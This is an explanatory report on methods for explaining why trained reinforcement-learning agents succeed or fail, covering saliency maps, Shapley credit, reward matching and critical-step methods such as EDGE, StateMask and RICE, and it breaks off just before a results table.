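# Explaining why a reinforcement-learning agent succeeds or fails after training: methods and their limits

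## What there is to explain about a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and, over many attempts, shifts toward the actions that bring more reward. Researchers have used the method to build programs that beat professionals at Go and poker, to control robots and, more recently, to train large language models. In most of these systems, a neural network chooses the actions. The trained network is a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them why the agent does well in one case and badly in another.

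Explainable reinforcement learning tries to find out why a trained agent succeeds or fails. It borrows many of its tools from research on image classifiers, but agents pose an extra difficulty because they make a chain of decisions rather than giving one answer per picture. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, points out that reward need not follow each decision. A decision can have consequences both immediately and much later, so when an episode ends badly, the mistake may lie many steps back.

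### A small grid task

In a simple example, an agent starts in the top left square of a four-by-four grid and has to reach a goal in the bottom right. The square one row up and one column to the left of the goal is a hole. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls into the hole. FrozenLake, a standard test task, works in much the same way.

The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the agent's square. The actions are moving up, down, left and right. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move, including the fall. In many tasks the agent receives only part of the state, called its observation. For example, a robot's camera may show only what is in front of it.

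A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A table could list these probabilities for a grid this small, but most tasks have far too many states, so a neural network computes them instead.

The return adds up the rewards of an episode. It usually counts later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

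Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the first move is step 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent that reaches the goal in six moves, the fewest possible, earns a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. An agent that takes eight moves earns about 0.48, and one that falls earns 0.

The value of a state under a policy π is the return that the agent can expect from that state onward if it keeps following π:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G \mid s_0 = s\,\right]$$

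Suppose the agent stands just left of the goal, with the hole directly above it, and the policy moves right half the time and up half the time. A move right is worth 1 and a move up is worth 0, so the value of the square is 0.5. The advantage of an action compares it with this average:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following the policy afterward. Subtracting the value of the square, 0.5, gives moving right an advantage of +0.5 and moving up an advantage of −0.5. If training makes the policy move right nine times in ten, the value of the square rises to 0.9 and the advantage of moving up drops to −0.9. How bad a mistake looks therefore depends on how good the agent already is, which matters for any method that ranks an agent's steps by importance.

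### How training shapes the policy

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is one of the most widely used training methods. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a method that alternates between two phases. In the collecting phase, the current policy runs in the environment for a set number of steps, often in several copies at once, and the program records each step. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists what each record contains: the state, the action, the reward, the log of the probability that the policy gave the action, an estimate of the state's value and an estimate of the action's advantage. The true value and advantage are unknown, so a second network, trained alongside the policy, estimates the value, and the program calculates the advantage from that estimate and the rewards.

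In the updating phase, the program goes through the stored records several times in small batches. It raises the probability of actions with a positive estimated advantage and lowers the probability of the others. Then it discards the records and the new policy collects fresh ones.

Reusing the same records is efficient, but it can push the policy too far because of a few lucky or unlucky episodes. PPO therefore clips the update. Once an action's probability has moved by a set fraction, commonly 20 percent, moving it further in that direction brings no gain. For example, if the probability of moving right was 0.5, raising it above 0.6 brings no further gain in that round. Schulman and colleagues compared versions with and without this limit on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The clipped version averaged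 0.82, while the version without any limit averaged −0.39, mainly because one task went very badly.

Training a language model fits the same scheme. The state is the question plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a rollout is one complete answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a variant called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the value network. The model samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in that work, and a reward model or a checking rule scores them. The advantage of an answer is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. In the basic version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so the training signal does not distinguish the step that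 determined the result from the filler around it. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when all the answers are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns essentially nothing from that question.

PPO and GRPO are online methods, in which the agent gathers its own data as it learns. In offline training, the agent learns from a fixed dataset produced by other policies or by people, which suits fields such as medicine where trial and error is dangerous. *DeepSeekMath* also compared training a model on correct answers sampled from the initial model (offline) with training it on correct answers sampled from the current model (online). The two methods performed similarly early in training, when the current model was still close to the initial one, but the online method did better later.

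An agent is easier to explain if it was trained offline, because removing one record from a fixed dataset leaves the others unchanged. In online training, a record changes the policy, which then collects different records. Hu and colleagues regard this loop as the central obstacle to tracing behavior back to data. Any account of a record's effect must therefore specify whether later data stay fixed when the record is removed (the replay effect) or the altered agent collects them again (the recollection effect). Rege (2026) formalizes this distinction in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*.

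### Two questions about one failure

"Why did the agent fail?" can be a question about a decision, meaning why the agent, as it now is, made a particular move or why an episode went as it did. It can also be a question about training, meaning what in the experience, reward, tasks, algorithm or chance events produced an agent that behaves this way. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1*, an outline of research on machine behavior, makes a similar distinction, drawing on the biologist Tinbergen, who separated the mechanisms that produce an animal's behavior from the development that shaped them.

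Suppose the trained agent in the grid does well from its usual starting square, going along the top row and down the right-hand column. A tester then starts it in the bottom left corner. It moves right twice, to a square next to the goal, and then moves up into the hole.

The answer to the decision question is clearly the move up in the square beside the goal, where the policy gives that move a probability of, say, 0.9. If the tester replaces only that move with a move right, the return rises from 0 to 0.81. The two moves before it were fine. The tester could also check whether the agent responds to the hole at all by shifting the hole in its observation and seeing whether the probabilities change.

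None of this explains how training led the policy to favor the hole. In one possible history, the value network started with an arbitrary estimate of −0.3 for the square beside the goal. In the first round of training, the agent reached that square a few times and fell into the hole each time. A fall is worth 0, which is 0.3 higher than the estimate, so the falls received an estimated advantage of +0.3 and the update made them more likely. More visits would have corrected the estimate, but the agent soon found the route along the top and hardly ever came back.

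Hu and colleagues looked for the records that most harmed learning in FrozenLake and found bad moves with high positive advantage estimates and good moves with negative ones.

The training question has several correct answers, even in this small case. The early falls are one, because without those records the policy would not have learned to prefer the move up. The tasks are another, because every training episode began in the top left corner, and random starting squares would have brought the agent back to the bottom row. The reward also mattered, since a penalty of 1 for falling would have changed the estimated advantage from +0.3 to −0.7. So did the algorithm. A method such as GRPO, which compares each return with a group average, could never have scored a fall above average, because a fall returns 0 and no return is lower.

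The agent also depends on chance. A seed, a number fixed at the start of training, determines the run's random choices, so the same settings with another seed produce a different agent. The grid is symmetrical, so with a different seed the agent might have settled on the route along the bottom and kept a similar flaw in the right-hand column. The fixed starting square explains why the agent left part of the grid unlearned, and the seed helps explain which part. If someone trains one agent, changes one thing and trains a second, a difference between the two may not come from that change, because they would probably have differed anyway.

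The answers are also useful to different people. An operator who needs this agent to get through tomorrow's run wants to know which move to override, while a developer about to train the next agent has more use for knowing about the starting squares. The answers don't conflict, though they can seem to if the two questions are confused.

### Kinds of explanation

Some agents have a built-in explanation because their designers give the policy a form that a person can read, such as a short list of rules or a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no checks ending in an action). Post-hoc explanation is an attempt to account, after training, for an agent that nobody designed to be readable. One post-hoc approach fits a decision tree that imitates the network, but the imitation can be wrong in places that matter. On the grid, a tree could match the network in every square except the one beside the goal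 and so miss the agent's only failure. A built-in explanation avoids that risk, but it helps mainly with the decision question. A complete table of the grid agent's probabilities would show its preference for the hole but not where that preference came from.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the move up, while a global explanation describes the whole policy, for instance by stating that the agent is reliable on the top route and unreliable on the bottom row.

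Beyond these two distinctions, there is little agreement on how to sort the methods. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group methods by whether they point to features of the observation, critical steps in an episode, influential training data or a policy that is directly readable. The first two groups belong to the decision question and the third to the training question. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, drew on twelve earlier surveys and found no consensus among them. He proposed a new scheme based on what is being explained: a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. The scheme does not include the history of training. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, argue that the division into subareas such as planning, robotics and reinforcement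 learning has left each with its own blind spots.

Saulières's survey classifies 176 works as explaining policies, 90 as explaining single actions and only 13 as explaining sequences. An agent usually succeeds or fails over a whole episode, so the smallest group is closest to this report's question. Saulières suspects that sequences get little attention because of the influence of research on classifiers, where there are no sequences to explain.

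### Three tests of an explanation

An explanation can be clear, plausible and wrong, and researchers have three main ways of finding out.

The most direct way to test an explanation is to intervene. If it names certain features, steps or training data as critical, disturbing them should hurt the agent's performance, and disturbing the rest should make little difference. Cheng and colleagues describe this as the common way to measure fidelity, the match between an explanation and what drives the agent. Swapping the one bad move on the grid is a test of this kind. Such tests can mislead when the disturbance creates a situation the agent never met in training. If the hole is erased from its observation, for example, the agent may act oddly just because the picture is unfamiliar.

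Testing a claim about training by intervention requires retraining the agent, which takes a lot of compute. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *RL-IF*. They scored training records by estimated influence, removed subsets of the data, retrained over two rounds of PPO with freshly collected rollouts, and checked how well the scores predicted the measured changes.

Researchers can also plant a cause and see whether the method finds it. For example, they could reverse the reward on a few hundred records from the bottom row, train the agent, and check whether those records come out at the top of the ranking. They would then know the right answer in advance, which they almost never do for an ordinary failure. But a planted cause is usually single and strong, while even the grid agent's fall had five contributing causes, so success with planted causes may overstate how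 well a method works on ordinary failures.

The remaining test is whether the explanation helps a person predict, repair or sensibly rely on the agent. Of the 238 works that Saulières places squarely in the field, only 55 include a user study, and what such a study measures matters. Someone who sees the hole brightly marked on a saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of the observation that supposedly matter most, may wrongly conclude that the agent avoids the hole. Asking that person to predict the agent's next move from the square beside the goal would reveal the mistake, while a questionnaire on how clear the picture was could easily miss it.

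## Experiments that change what the agent sees

If a tester hides the hole from the grid agent's observation and the agent still moves up with probability 0.9, the hole did not influence that choice. Many explanation methods repeat this experiment for each part of the observation and show the results as a saliency map. These methods need no retraining and little knowledge of the network's internals.

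### How blurring produces a map

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) describes a version for agents that play video games from the screen image. The program blurs a small patch of one frame. The blur fades out gradually because a hard-edged gray square would add new shapes to the picture. The program feeds the altered frame to the network, compares the output with the original output, and moves on to the next patch, five pixels away. Once it has covered the frame, it colors each patch by how much blurring it changed the output.

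The score for a blur centered at position $(i,j)$ is

$$S_{\pi}(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the original frame, $I'_{ij}$ is the blurred one, and $\pi_u$ is the list of raw action scores that the network converts into probabilities. The formula gives half the sum of the squared changes in these scores. A second map shows half the squared change in the network's estimate of the state's value.

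To test whether the method could find a known cause, Greydanus and colleagues added pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the move a strong agent would make, and trained new agents to copy the strong agent. Control agents got random pixels in the same place. Nobody could tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly distinguished them in all three games. This is good evidence that blurring can find a strong, localized cause, although these agents learned by imitation and not from reward.

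Ordinary maps are harder to interpret. In Pong, blurring the agent's own paddle changed the policy, but blurring the approaching ball barely did. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this opponent. But the program blurs only the current frame, and the network has a memory, so it may have retained the ball's position from earlier frames.

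### Effects specific to one action

The blurring score adds up changes over all the actions, so it can mark objects that have little to do with the action being explained. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from chess. White moves a bishop and traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes the position much worse whatever White does, so earlier scores mark it as important. These scores also mark a black pawn whose removal only makes a different bishop move more attractive.

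Puri and colleagues' method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), aims to leave out both pieces. It starts from the agent's estimated return for each action and converts these estimates into positive shares that add up to 1. It then measures how much share the chosen action $\hat{a}$ loses when a feature disappears and the state changes from $s$ to $s'$:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$$

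Next it sets the chosen action aside, rescales the shares of the other actions so that they add up to 1, and measures how far these have shifted. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is 0 if nothing has shifted and grows with the difference. The final score combines the two quantities:

$$K = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

This is a harmonic mean, which is low if either $K$ or $\Delta p$ is low. A feature therefore scores high only if removing it makes the chosen action less attractive and leaves the balance among the other actions roughly unchanged.

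The two scores can disagree. Suppose a driving agent steers left around a car parked on the right, and a tester hides first the right-hand lane marking and then the parked car. The probabilities are invented:

| What the agent sees | Steer left | Steer right | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Lane marking hidden | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Parked car hidden | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.07 |

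For these probabilities, the blurring score is ½(0.04² + 0.35² + 0.39²), or about 0.14, for the lane marking and about 0.04 for the parked car, so the lane marking looks more than three times as important.

SARFA reverses the order. Hiding the marking lowers the probability of steering left by only 0.04, but steering right's share of the remaining probability falls from 90 percent to 19 percent, so $D$ is about 1.42, $K$ is about 0.41 and the score is about 0.07. Hiding the car lowers the probability of steering left by 0.20 and keeps the other two actions in the same nine-to-one ratio, so $D$ is 0, $K$ is 1 and the score is 0.33.

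SARFA better explains why the agent steered left, because without the parked car it would most likely have steered right. The blurring score shows what the whole policy depends on at that moment, which may interest someone worried about sudden braking.

Puri and colleagues checked SARFA on 100 chess puzzles in which three strong players had marked the important pieces. SARFA's maps matched the players' marks better than those of two earlier methods, and less expert players solved more puzzles with the maps than without them. Neither result shows that the marked pieces determined the program's choice, because a program can find a good move in a different way from a human expert. The chess program tested, Stockfish, also chose its moves by searching ahead with a heuristic evaluation and was not trained by reinforcement learning.

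### Credit for the action and credit for the return

An object can change how an agent acts without changing how well it performs. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) builds on this distinction and extends a method they first published in 2023.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are the features of the state. Imagine revealing the features to the agent one at a time in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the result at the moment the feature appears, taken over all possible orders:

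$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $v(C)$ is the result when the agent knows only the features in $C$. The fraction is the probability that, in a random ordering of the features, exactly those in $C$ come before feature $i$. The credits add up to the difference between the result when the agent knows every feature and the result when it knows none, and a feature that never changes the result gets zero credit.

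What a feature's credit means depends on what $v$ measures. The credit is the feature's contribution to the agent's choice if $v$ is the probability of an action, and to the outcome if $v$ is the expected return. Beechey and colleagues calculate contributions to the expected return by withholding features in one state only and letting the agent follow its normal policy everywhere else.

In one example, a vehicle follows road signs that give a direction and a distance. Each move has a reward of −1, and arriving earns 10. At the first junction the sign points right, but a left turn leads to the destination by an equally long route, so the return is 8 either way. The vehicle would turn right half the time without the sign, but always turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance. Direction and distance therefore each get 0.25 for their effect on the choice and 0 for their effect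 on the return. At the second junction, a wrong turn ends the trip. The expected return is 9 if the vehicle sees either the direction or the distance and 4 if it has to guess, so each gets 2.5 for its effect on the return.

A saliency map of the policy would mark the sign at both junctions, although the first sign had no bearing on success. A map of the value estimate doesn't solve the problem, because it shows what changes the agent's forecast of the return, not what changes the return itself. Beechey and colleagues give the example of tic-tac-toe between two perfect players. Every game is a draw, so the correct forecast is always 0 and no square gets credit for it. But when the agent must block a winning line, the opponent's two marks get the most credit for the return, because the agent would lose if it couldn't see them.

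Credit for the return still measures only the value of information. *BXRL* (2026) points out that a feature can play a large part in how the environment works and get no credit, because knowing it wouldn't improve the agent's decisions. For example, a headwind that slows a vehicle equally on every route might be the main reason it arrives late, but a Shapley analysis of the vehicle's observations would give the headwind zero credit.

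The calculation also takes a lot of computation, since $n$ features form $2^n$ subsets. Beechey and colleagues say exact values are close to their limit in a four-by-four game of Minesweeper, which has 16 features and about 175,000 states. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate the values instead. In a code-breaking game with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error against the exact values fell below 0.01. They also ran versions with up to 36 features, where training converged reliably, but they had no exact values to compare with. Those larger runs estimated credit only for the choice of action, so the evidence that the method accurately estimates credit for the return comes from small games.

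Even exact Shapley values are easy to misread. Beechey and colleagues correct their own 2023 paper, in which they had mixed up the contributions of two coordinates in a taxi game. They also warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms.

### Matching actions and matching rewards

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar criticism of saliency maps. They use the term "action matching" for the usual approach, which looks for the parts of the observation that the agent needs in order to act as before. They argue that this explains the network's output but misses the agent's purpose, which is to collect reward. Steering left by 0.12 or by 0.15 may avoid the same oncoming car and earn the same reward, but action matching will still mark the parts of the observation that determine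 which of the two the agent chooses. A move to the right may catch a ball in one task and dodge a ball in another, but action matching gives both moves the same explanation.

Their alternative trains a second network to mask parts of the observation. The network is trained to keep the reward from the masked picture close to the reward from the full picture, and it is penalized for leaving much of the picture visible. In Duckietown, a driving simulator that rewards speed and keeping to the right side of the lane, action matching marked the left white line, the middle yellow line and the right white line. Reward matching usually marked only the right white line.

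Yang and colleagues then removed the lines one at a time and let the agent drive. It did about as well without the yellow line, slightly worse without the left line and much worse without the right line. This kind of test is the most relevant to explaining success because it measures what the agent achieves after the change. Reward matching had correctly identified the line that mattered most.

However, the yellow line did affect the agent. Removing it made the agent's exact steering harder to reproduce from the masked picture, and adding more yellow lines made it easier. Yang and colleagues accept that action matching helps people predict an agent's actions. They retrained the agent without a yellow line, found that action matching still marked the line, and took this as further proof that the mark was irrelevant. That conclusion is less secure, because a network can react to something that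 was absent from its training.

The method's main version compares the reward of a single step, so it can miss later consequences. A version that compared ten steps marked the same lines, but further ahead on the road.

In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) test explanations by action matching. They try to infer the agent's action from the saliency scores and some prior knowledge of the game, such as how far each object is from the agent, and count how often they are right. In their Atari experiments, they inferred the action more accurately from scores computed by altering observations than from the alternatives. This supports using such scores to explain the agent's choices, but the vehicle at the first junction shows why it doesn't support using them to explain the return.

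### Moving the objects in the game

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers used saliency maps and tested three typical conclusions. Among 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents that rested on maps, all from 11 of the papers. In every claim, researchers took a bright area to show where the agent was focusing, and in 40 they also explained its behavior. Only 3 claims came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

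For their own tests, they used rebuilt versions of two Atari games in which a tester can change the game's state directly. The game then draws the new picture itself, so the result looks like ordinary play. They made maps by blurring patches, by masking whole objects and by calculating how sensitive the output was to each pixel.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight it. The hypothesis was that the agent recognizes a half-finished tunnel and aims at it. Shifting the bricks sideways changed the tunnel's salience, which fell as the tunnel moved left and rose as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The tunnel's salience depended heavily on its position on the screen, so the hypothesis failed.

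The second game, Amidar, is a maze with enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to familiar routes. Four experiments tested this by resetting the display to zero at intervals, filling it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward changed in all four, typically because the agent died early, but the score stayed about as salient as before. Changes in salience correlated only weakly with changes in reward, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27 for the object-masking maps. The lost reward suggests that the display did affect the agent, but the display's salience was a poor guide to how much harm a change would do.

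The last hypothesis was that enemies become salient when they come close, because the agent has learned to spot and avoid them. Object masking showed no consistent relation between distance and salience. With blurring, nearer enemies were slightly more salient in ordinary play, but the relation mostly vanished when the researchers moved the enemies directly. This suggests that a confound, something else in the game that varied with distance, produced the pattern.

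The tests did not support any of the three hypotheses. They covered only two games and one training method, and the researchers chose which hypotheses to test, so the result doesn't give a general failure rate. It also doesn't mean that the maps were wrong about the frames they came from, since blurring the original tunnel did change the network's output. The mistake was to treat a bright patch as evidence of an idea such as aiming at tunnels, and explanations of an agent's success usually depend on that kind of inference.

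### Unfamiliar pictures and correlated objects

Blurring part of a Pong frame can smear the ball, which never happens in ordinary play. If the agent's output then changes a lot, the blurred patch may have held important information, or the image may only have been unfamiliar. Removing whole objects can be worse. Puri and colleagues had to exempt the kings when removing chess pieces, because a position without a king is illegal.

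The same problem affects fidelity tests that hide the most salient parts of the picture. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, notes that the results depend on the size of the hidden regions and what replaces them, and that filling them with a fixed value can distort the comparison. Yang and colleagues' Atari results should be read with the same caution. When the agent saw only the marked pixels in the racing game Enduro, it scored 2,802 with reward matching, 2,755 with trained action matching and 1,741 with a perturbation map. But the first two methods have an advantage because they train their masks to keep the agent working on masked pictures.

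Beechey and colleagues avoid impossible pictures by averaging the policy over states that the agent visits and that share the known features. But this credits any feature from which the action can be inferred, even if the policy doesn't use it. Suppose the vehicle's policy depends only on the direction on the road sign. On its usual route, the right arrow always comes with 10 miles and the left arrow with 2, so the action can be inferred equally well from the distance, which gets the same credit as the direction. Filling in the distance independently would correctly give it zero credit, because the policy doesn't use it, but would also create signs that don't exist.

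Methods that hide one feature at a time can also miss features that matter. If a vehicle's policy can use either the direction or the distance, hiding only one doesn't change its actions, so the map marks neither as important even though the policy needs at least one of them. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that SARFA scores each feature separately and that correlated features may produce incorrect maps.

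### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of saliency maps can accept most of this and still argue that the maps are an easy way to decide what to test. When Greydanus and colleagues looked at weak Ms. Pac-Man agents, the maps showed little response to the ghosts. This led them to check the reward, and they found that it included no penalty for being caught by a ghost. Maps of single decisions had pointed to a possible flaw in the training, though only retraining with a penalty could confirm it.

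Two of the three tested claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey show how researchers can test what a visualization suggests. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Pac-Man agent had memorized its routes. They put an extra pellet beside a familiar route, and the agent went past without eating it. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had not learned to surface for air. They ran more episodes and found that it mostly died of suffocation. In both cases, the visualization suggested what to check, and the agent's behavior provided the convincing evidence. Atrey and colleagues recommend this exploratory use of visualizations.

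Practice has changed slowly. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency maps as still mainly an exploratory tool for such agents and identifies only two earlier studies that analyzed them systematically and quantitatively. One of these, from 2021, found that as PPO agents trained, their salient areas moved closer to where human players look, and that this shift correlated with better play. The correlation doesn't show whether the shift caused the improvement. Beechey and Şimşek's 2025 Shapley work defines more exactly what a feature gets credit for, but they had not yet run user studies or tried the method in practical deployments. For now, a claim that an object made an agent succeed needs to be tested by changing that object realistically and measuring the return.

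## Experiments that replace the agent's actions at chosen steps

A tester can also override the agent's action without changing its observation. On the grid, swapping one move was enough to identify the mistake because the episode had only three steps and the better move was obvious. In a long video game, nobody knows in advance which steps to change or what the agent should have done instead. Researchers have therefore built methods that search an episode for critical steps, those where the agent's action strongly affects the return.

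### Predicting the result from recorded games

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts from recordings. The method collects a trained agent's episodes, along with the final reward of each, and fits a model that predicts the reward from the states and actions. A recurrent network, which reads the episode in order, summarizes each step as a list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, turns each summary into a single number $f_t$. The predicted reward is a weighted sum of these numbers:

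$$\hat{y} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t f_t$$

A step with a large weight $w_t$ counts as important. In the main version, the weights are the same for every episode, so a large weight might mark the 40th step of a typical game. To explain a particular game, Guo and colleagues also include the steps that correlate strongly with the important ones.

In a Pong game that the agent lost, Guo and colleagues' method highlighted the last few steps, where the paddle missed the ball. They concluded that the agent lost because it was out of position. But the mistake that put it out of position must have come earlier, and the point may already have been lost by the time of the highlighted steps. Fitting a model to recordings can't separate steps that cause a result from steps that only reveal it, because both predict the result equally well.

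They therefore also took the 30 steps that most often ranked as important in 2,000 games the agent had won, and made the agent act at random at those steps in 500 new games. Its win rate in Pong fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points for steps chosen by four other methods. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a simulated runner has to get past a blocker, the difference was much smaller, with a drop of 35 points compared with 29 to 34 for the other methods.

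### Learning where random actions do no harm

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, build the intervention into the method itself. They train a second network, the mask, which sees each state and decides whether to override the agent. If the mask outputs $m_t = 0$, the agent's action $a_t$ goes ahead. If it outputs 1, a random action takes its place:

$$a_t^{\text{taken}} = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } m_t = 0 \\ a_{\text{random}} & \text{if } m_t = 1 \end{cases}$$

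The agent's policy π stays fixed, and training adjusts only the mask's parameters θ. The aim is to keep the expected return η of the masked agent, $\bar{\pi}_\theta$, as close as possible to the original:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\bigl|\,\eta(\bar{\pi}_\theta) - \eta(\pi)\,\bigr|$$

A mask that never overrode the agent's actions would leave its return unchanged, so the full objective also includes a minimum rate of overriding. After training, a step's importance is the probability that the mask lets the agent's action stand. In Pong, the mask overrides the agent while the ball flies toward the opponent and lets the agent act as the ball comes back. Across ten games, masking changed the agent's average return by a mean of about 5 percent and a maximum of 15 percent.

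Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, simplify the training. They drop the comparison with the original return and train the mask to get as much reward as it can, with a small bonus α for each override:

$$R'_t = R_t + \alpha\, m_t$$

This cut training time by 16.8 percent on average. A theorem justifies the change: if a random action is never better on average than the agent's own choice, in any state, the masked agent cannot earn a higher expected return than the original. The proof writes the difference in return as

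$$\eta(\bar{\pi}) - \eta(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[\bigl(1-\xi(s)\bigr)\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{random}}\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\Bigr]$$

Here $\xi(s)$ is the probability that the mask keeps the agent's action in state $s$, and the outer average is over the states that the masked agent visits. The agent's own actions drop out because their average advantage is zero. This leaves the random actions, whose average advantage is zero or negative by assumption. The masked return therefore cannot exceed the original, so maximizing it minimizes the difference between the two.

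This assumption fails for the flawed grid agent. In the square beside the goal, the agent moves up into the hole with probability 0.9 and right into the goal with probability 0.1, so the square is worth 0.1. Moving right is worth 1 and moving up is worth 0. Moving left or bumping into the bottom edge slightly delays the agent's next try, so these moves are worth 0.081 and 0.09, respectively. A random choice among the four moves is worth about 0.29 on average, an advantage of +0.19 over the agent's own policy.

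If the mask always overrides the agent in that square, the expected return from the bottom left corner rises from 0.08 to 0.35. RICE's objective rewards the override twice, through the higher return and through the bonus, so the fatal move gets a low importance score. StateMask's objective penalizes the rise of 0.27 as an error, which discourages the override.

The StateMask experiments had already shown this effect. Cheng and colleagues compared their mask with one trained only to maximize return, using weak agents, most taken from halfway through training. In the board game Breakthrough, the simpler mask changed the average return by 29 percent, compared with 13 percent for StateMask. The masked agents played better than the originals, and the simpler mask missed steps that had caused defeats. RICE is meant for agents that have stopped improving, the agents most likely to violate the assumption.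 But its explanations scored about as well as StateMask's on all eight tasks in the main comparison, so serious violations of the assumption may have been rare in those tasks.

### Measuring the lost reward

Those scores come from a fidelity test that Guo and colleagues introduced. The tester finds the longest unbroken stretch among the steps that a method ranks highest, then replays the recorded game up to that stretch, makes the agent act at random until the stretch ends and lets the policy finish the game. The rest of the game has to be run again because changing an action changes the states that follow.

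If the stretch covers $l$ of the game's $L$ steps and the final reward changes by $d$, the score in the StateMask version is

$$\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible change. For example, if randomizing 5 percent of a game changes the reward by half the possible amount, the score is log 10, or about 2.3. RICE uses a window of fixed width and chooses the position with the highest average importance.

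StateMask scored higher than EDGE and two methods based on the agent's value estimates in all ten games. In a related experiment, Cheng and colleagues randomized the agent's actions at a set share of steps in 500 games and recorded how many percentage points its win rate fell. "Highest value" picks the states with the highest value estimates, and "value gap" picks those where the best action's estimated value is furthest above the average. Researchers also use value-based scores to choose scenes for video summaries of an agent.

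| Game | Steps randomized | EDGE | Highest value | Value gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10% | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| Pong | 30% | 71.1 | 70.1 | 62.6 | 86.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 10% | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 30% | 11.7 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| StarCraft II | 10% | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |
| StarCraft II | 30% | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

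StateMask's lead over other methods is clearest when the agent's actions are randomized at only a few steps. When 30 percent of steps are randomized, the StarCraft agent loses nearly every game, whichever method chose the steps. The comparison lacks a control in which the steps are chosen at random. RICE's fidelity test included this control, and both StateMask's mask and RICE's own beat it on every task.

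The test ignores the sign of the change, so a move that saved the game and a move that ruined it can score the same. It also examines only one unbroken stretch, so no trial randomizes two decisive moves that are far apart. Guo and colleagues suggest testing several stretches. Some of the effect may also come from putting the agent in unfamiliar situations, as with altered pictures.

A high score is also less surprising for a mask than for EDGE, because the mask was trained to find steps that tolerate random actions and the test measures almost the same thing. The score confirms that the mask learned its task, but it can't show that randomizing actions is the right way to define a critical step.

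### Retraining from critical steps

RICE is mainly meant to improve agents that have stopped learning. It runs the agent, finds the most critical state and resets the simulator to that state to begin some training episodes, while the others begin from the usual start. Training continues with PPO and an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The control differs only in restarting from a randomly chosen step of the agent's episode. The table gives final rewards for every task except malware, in which the agent alters malicious files to evade a detector. For that task, it gives the agent's success rate in percent.

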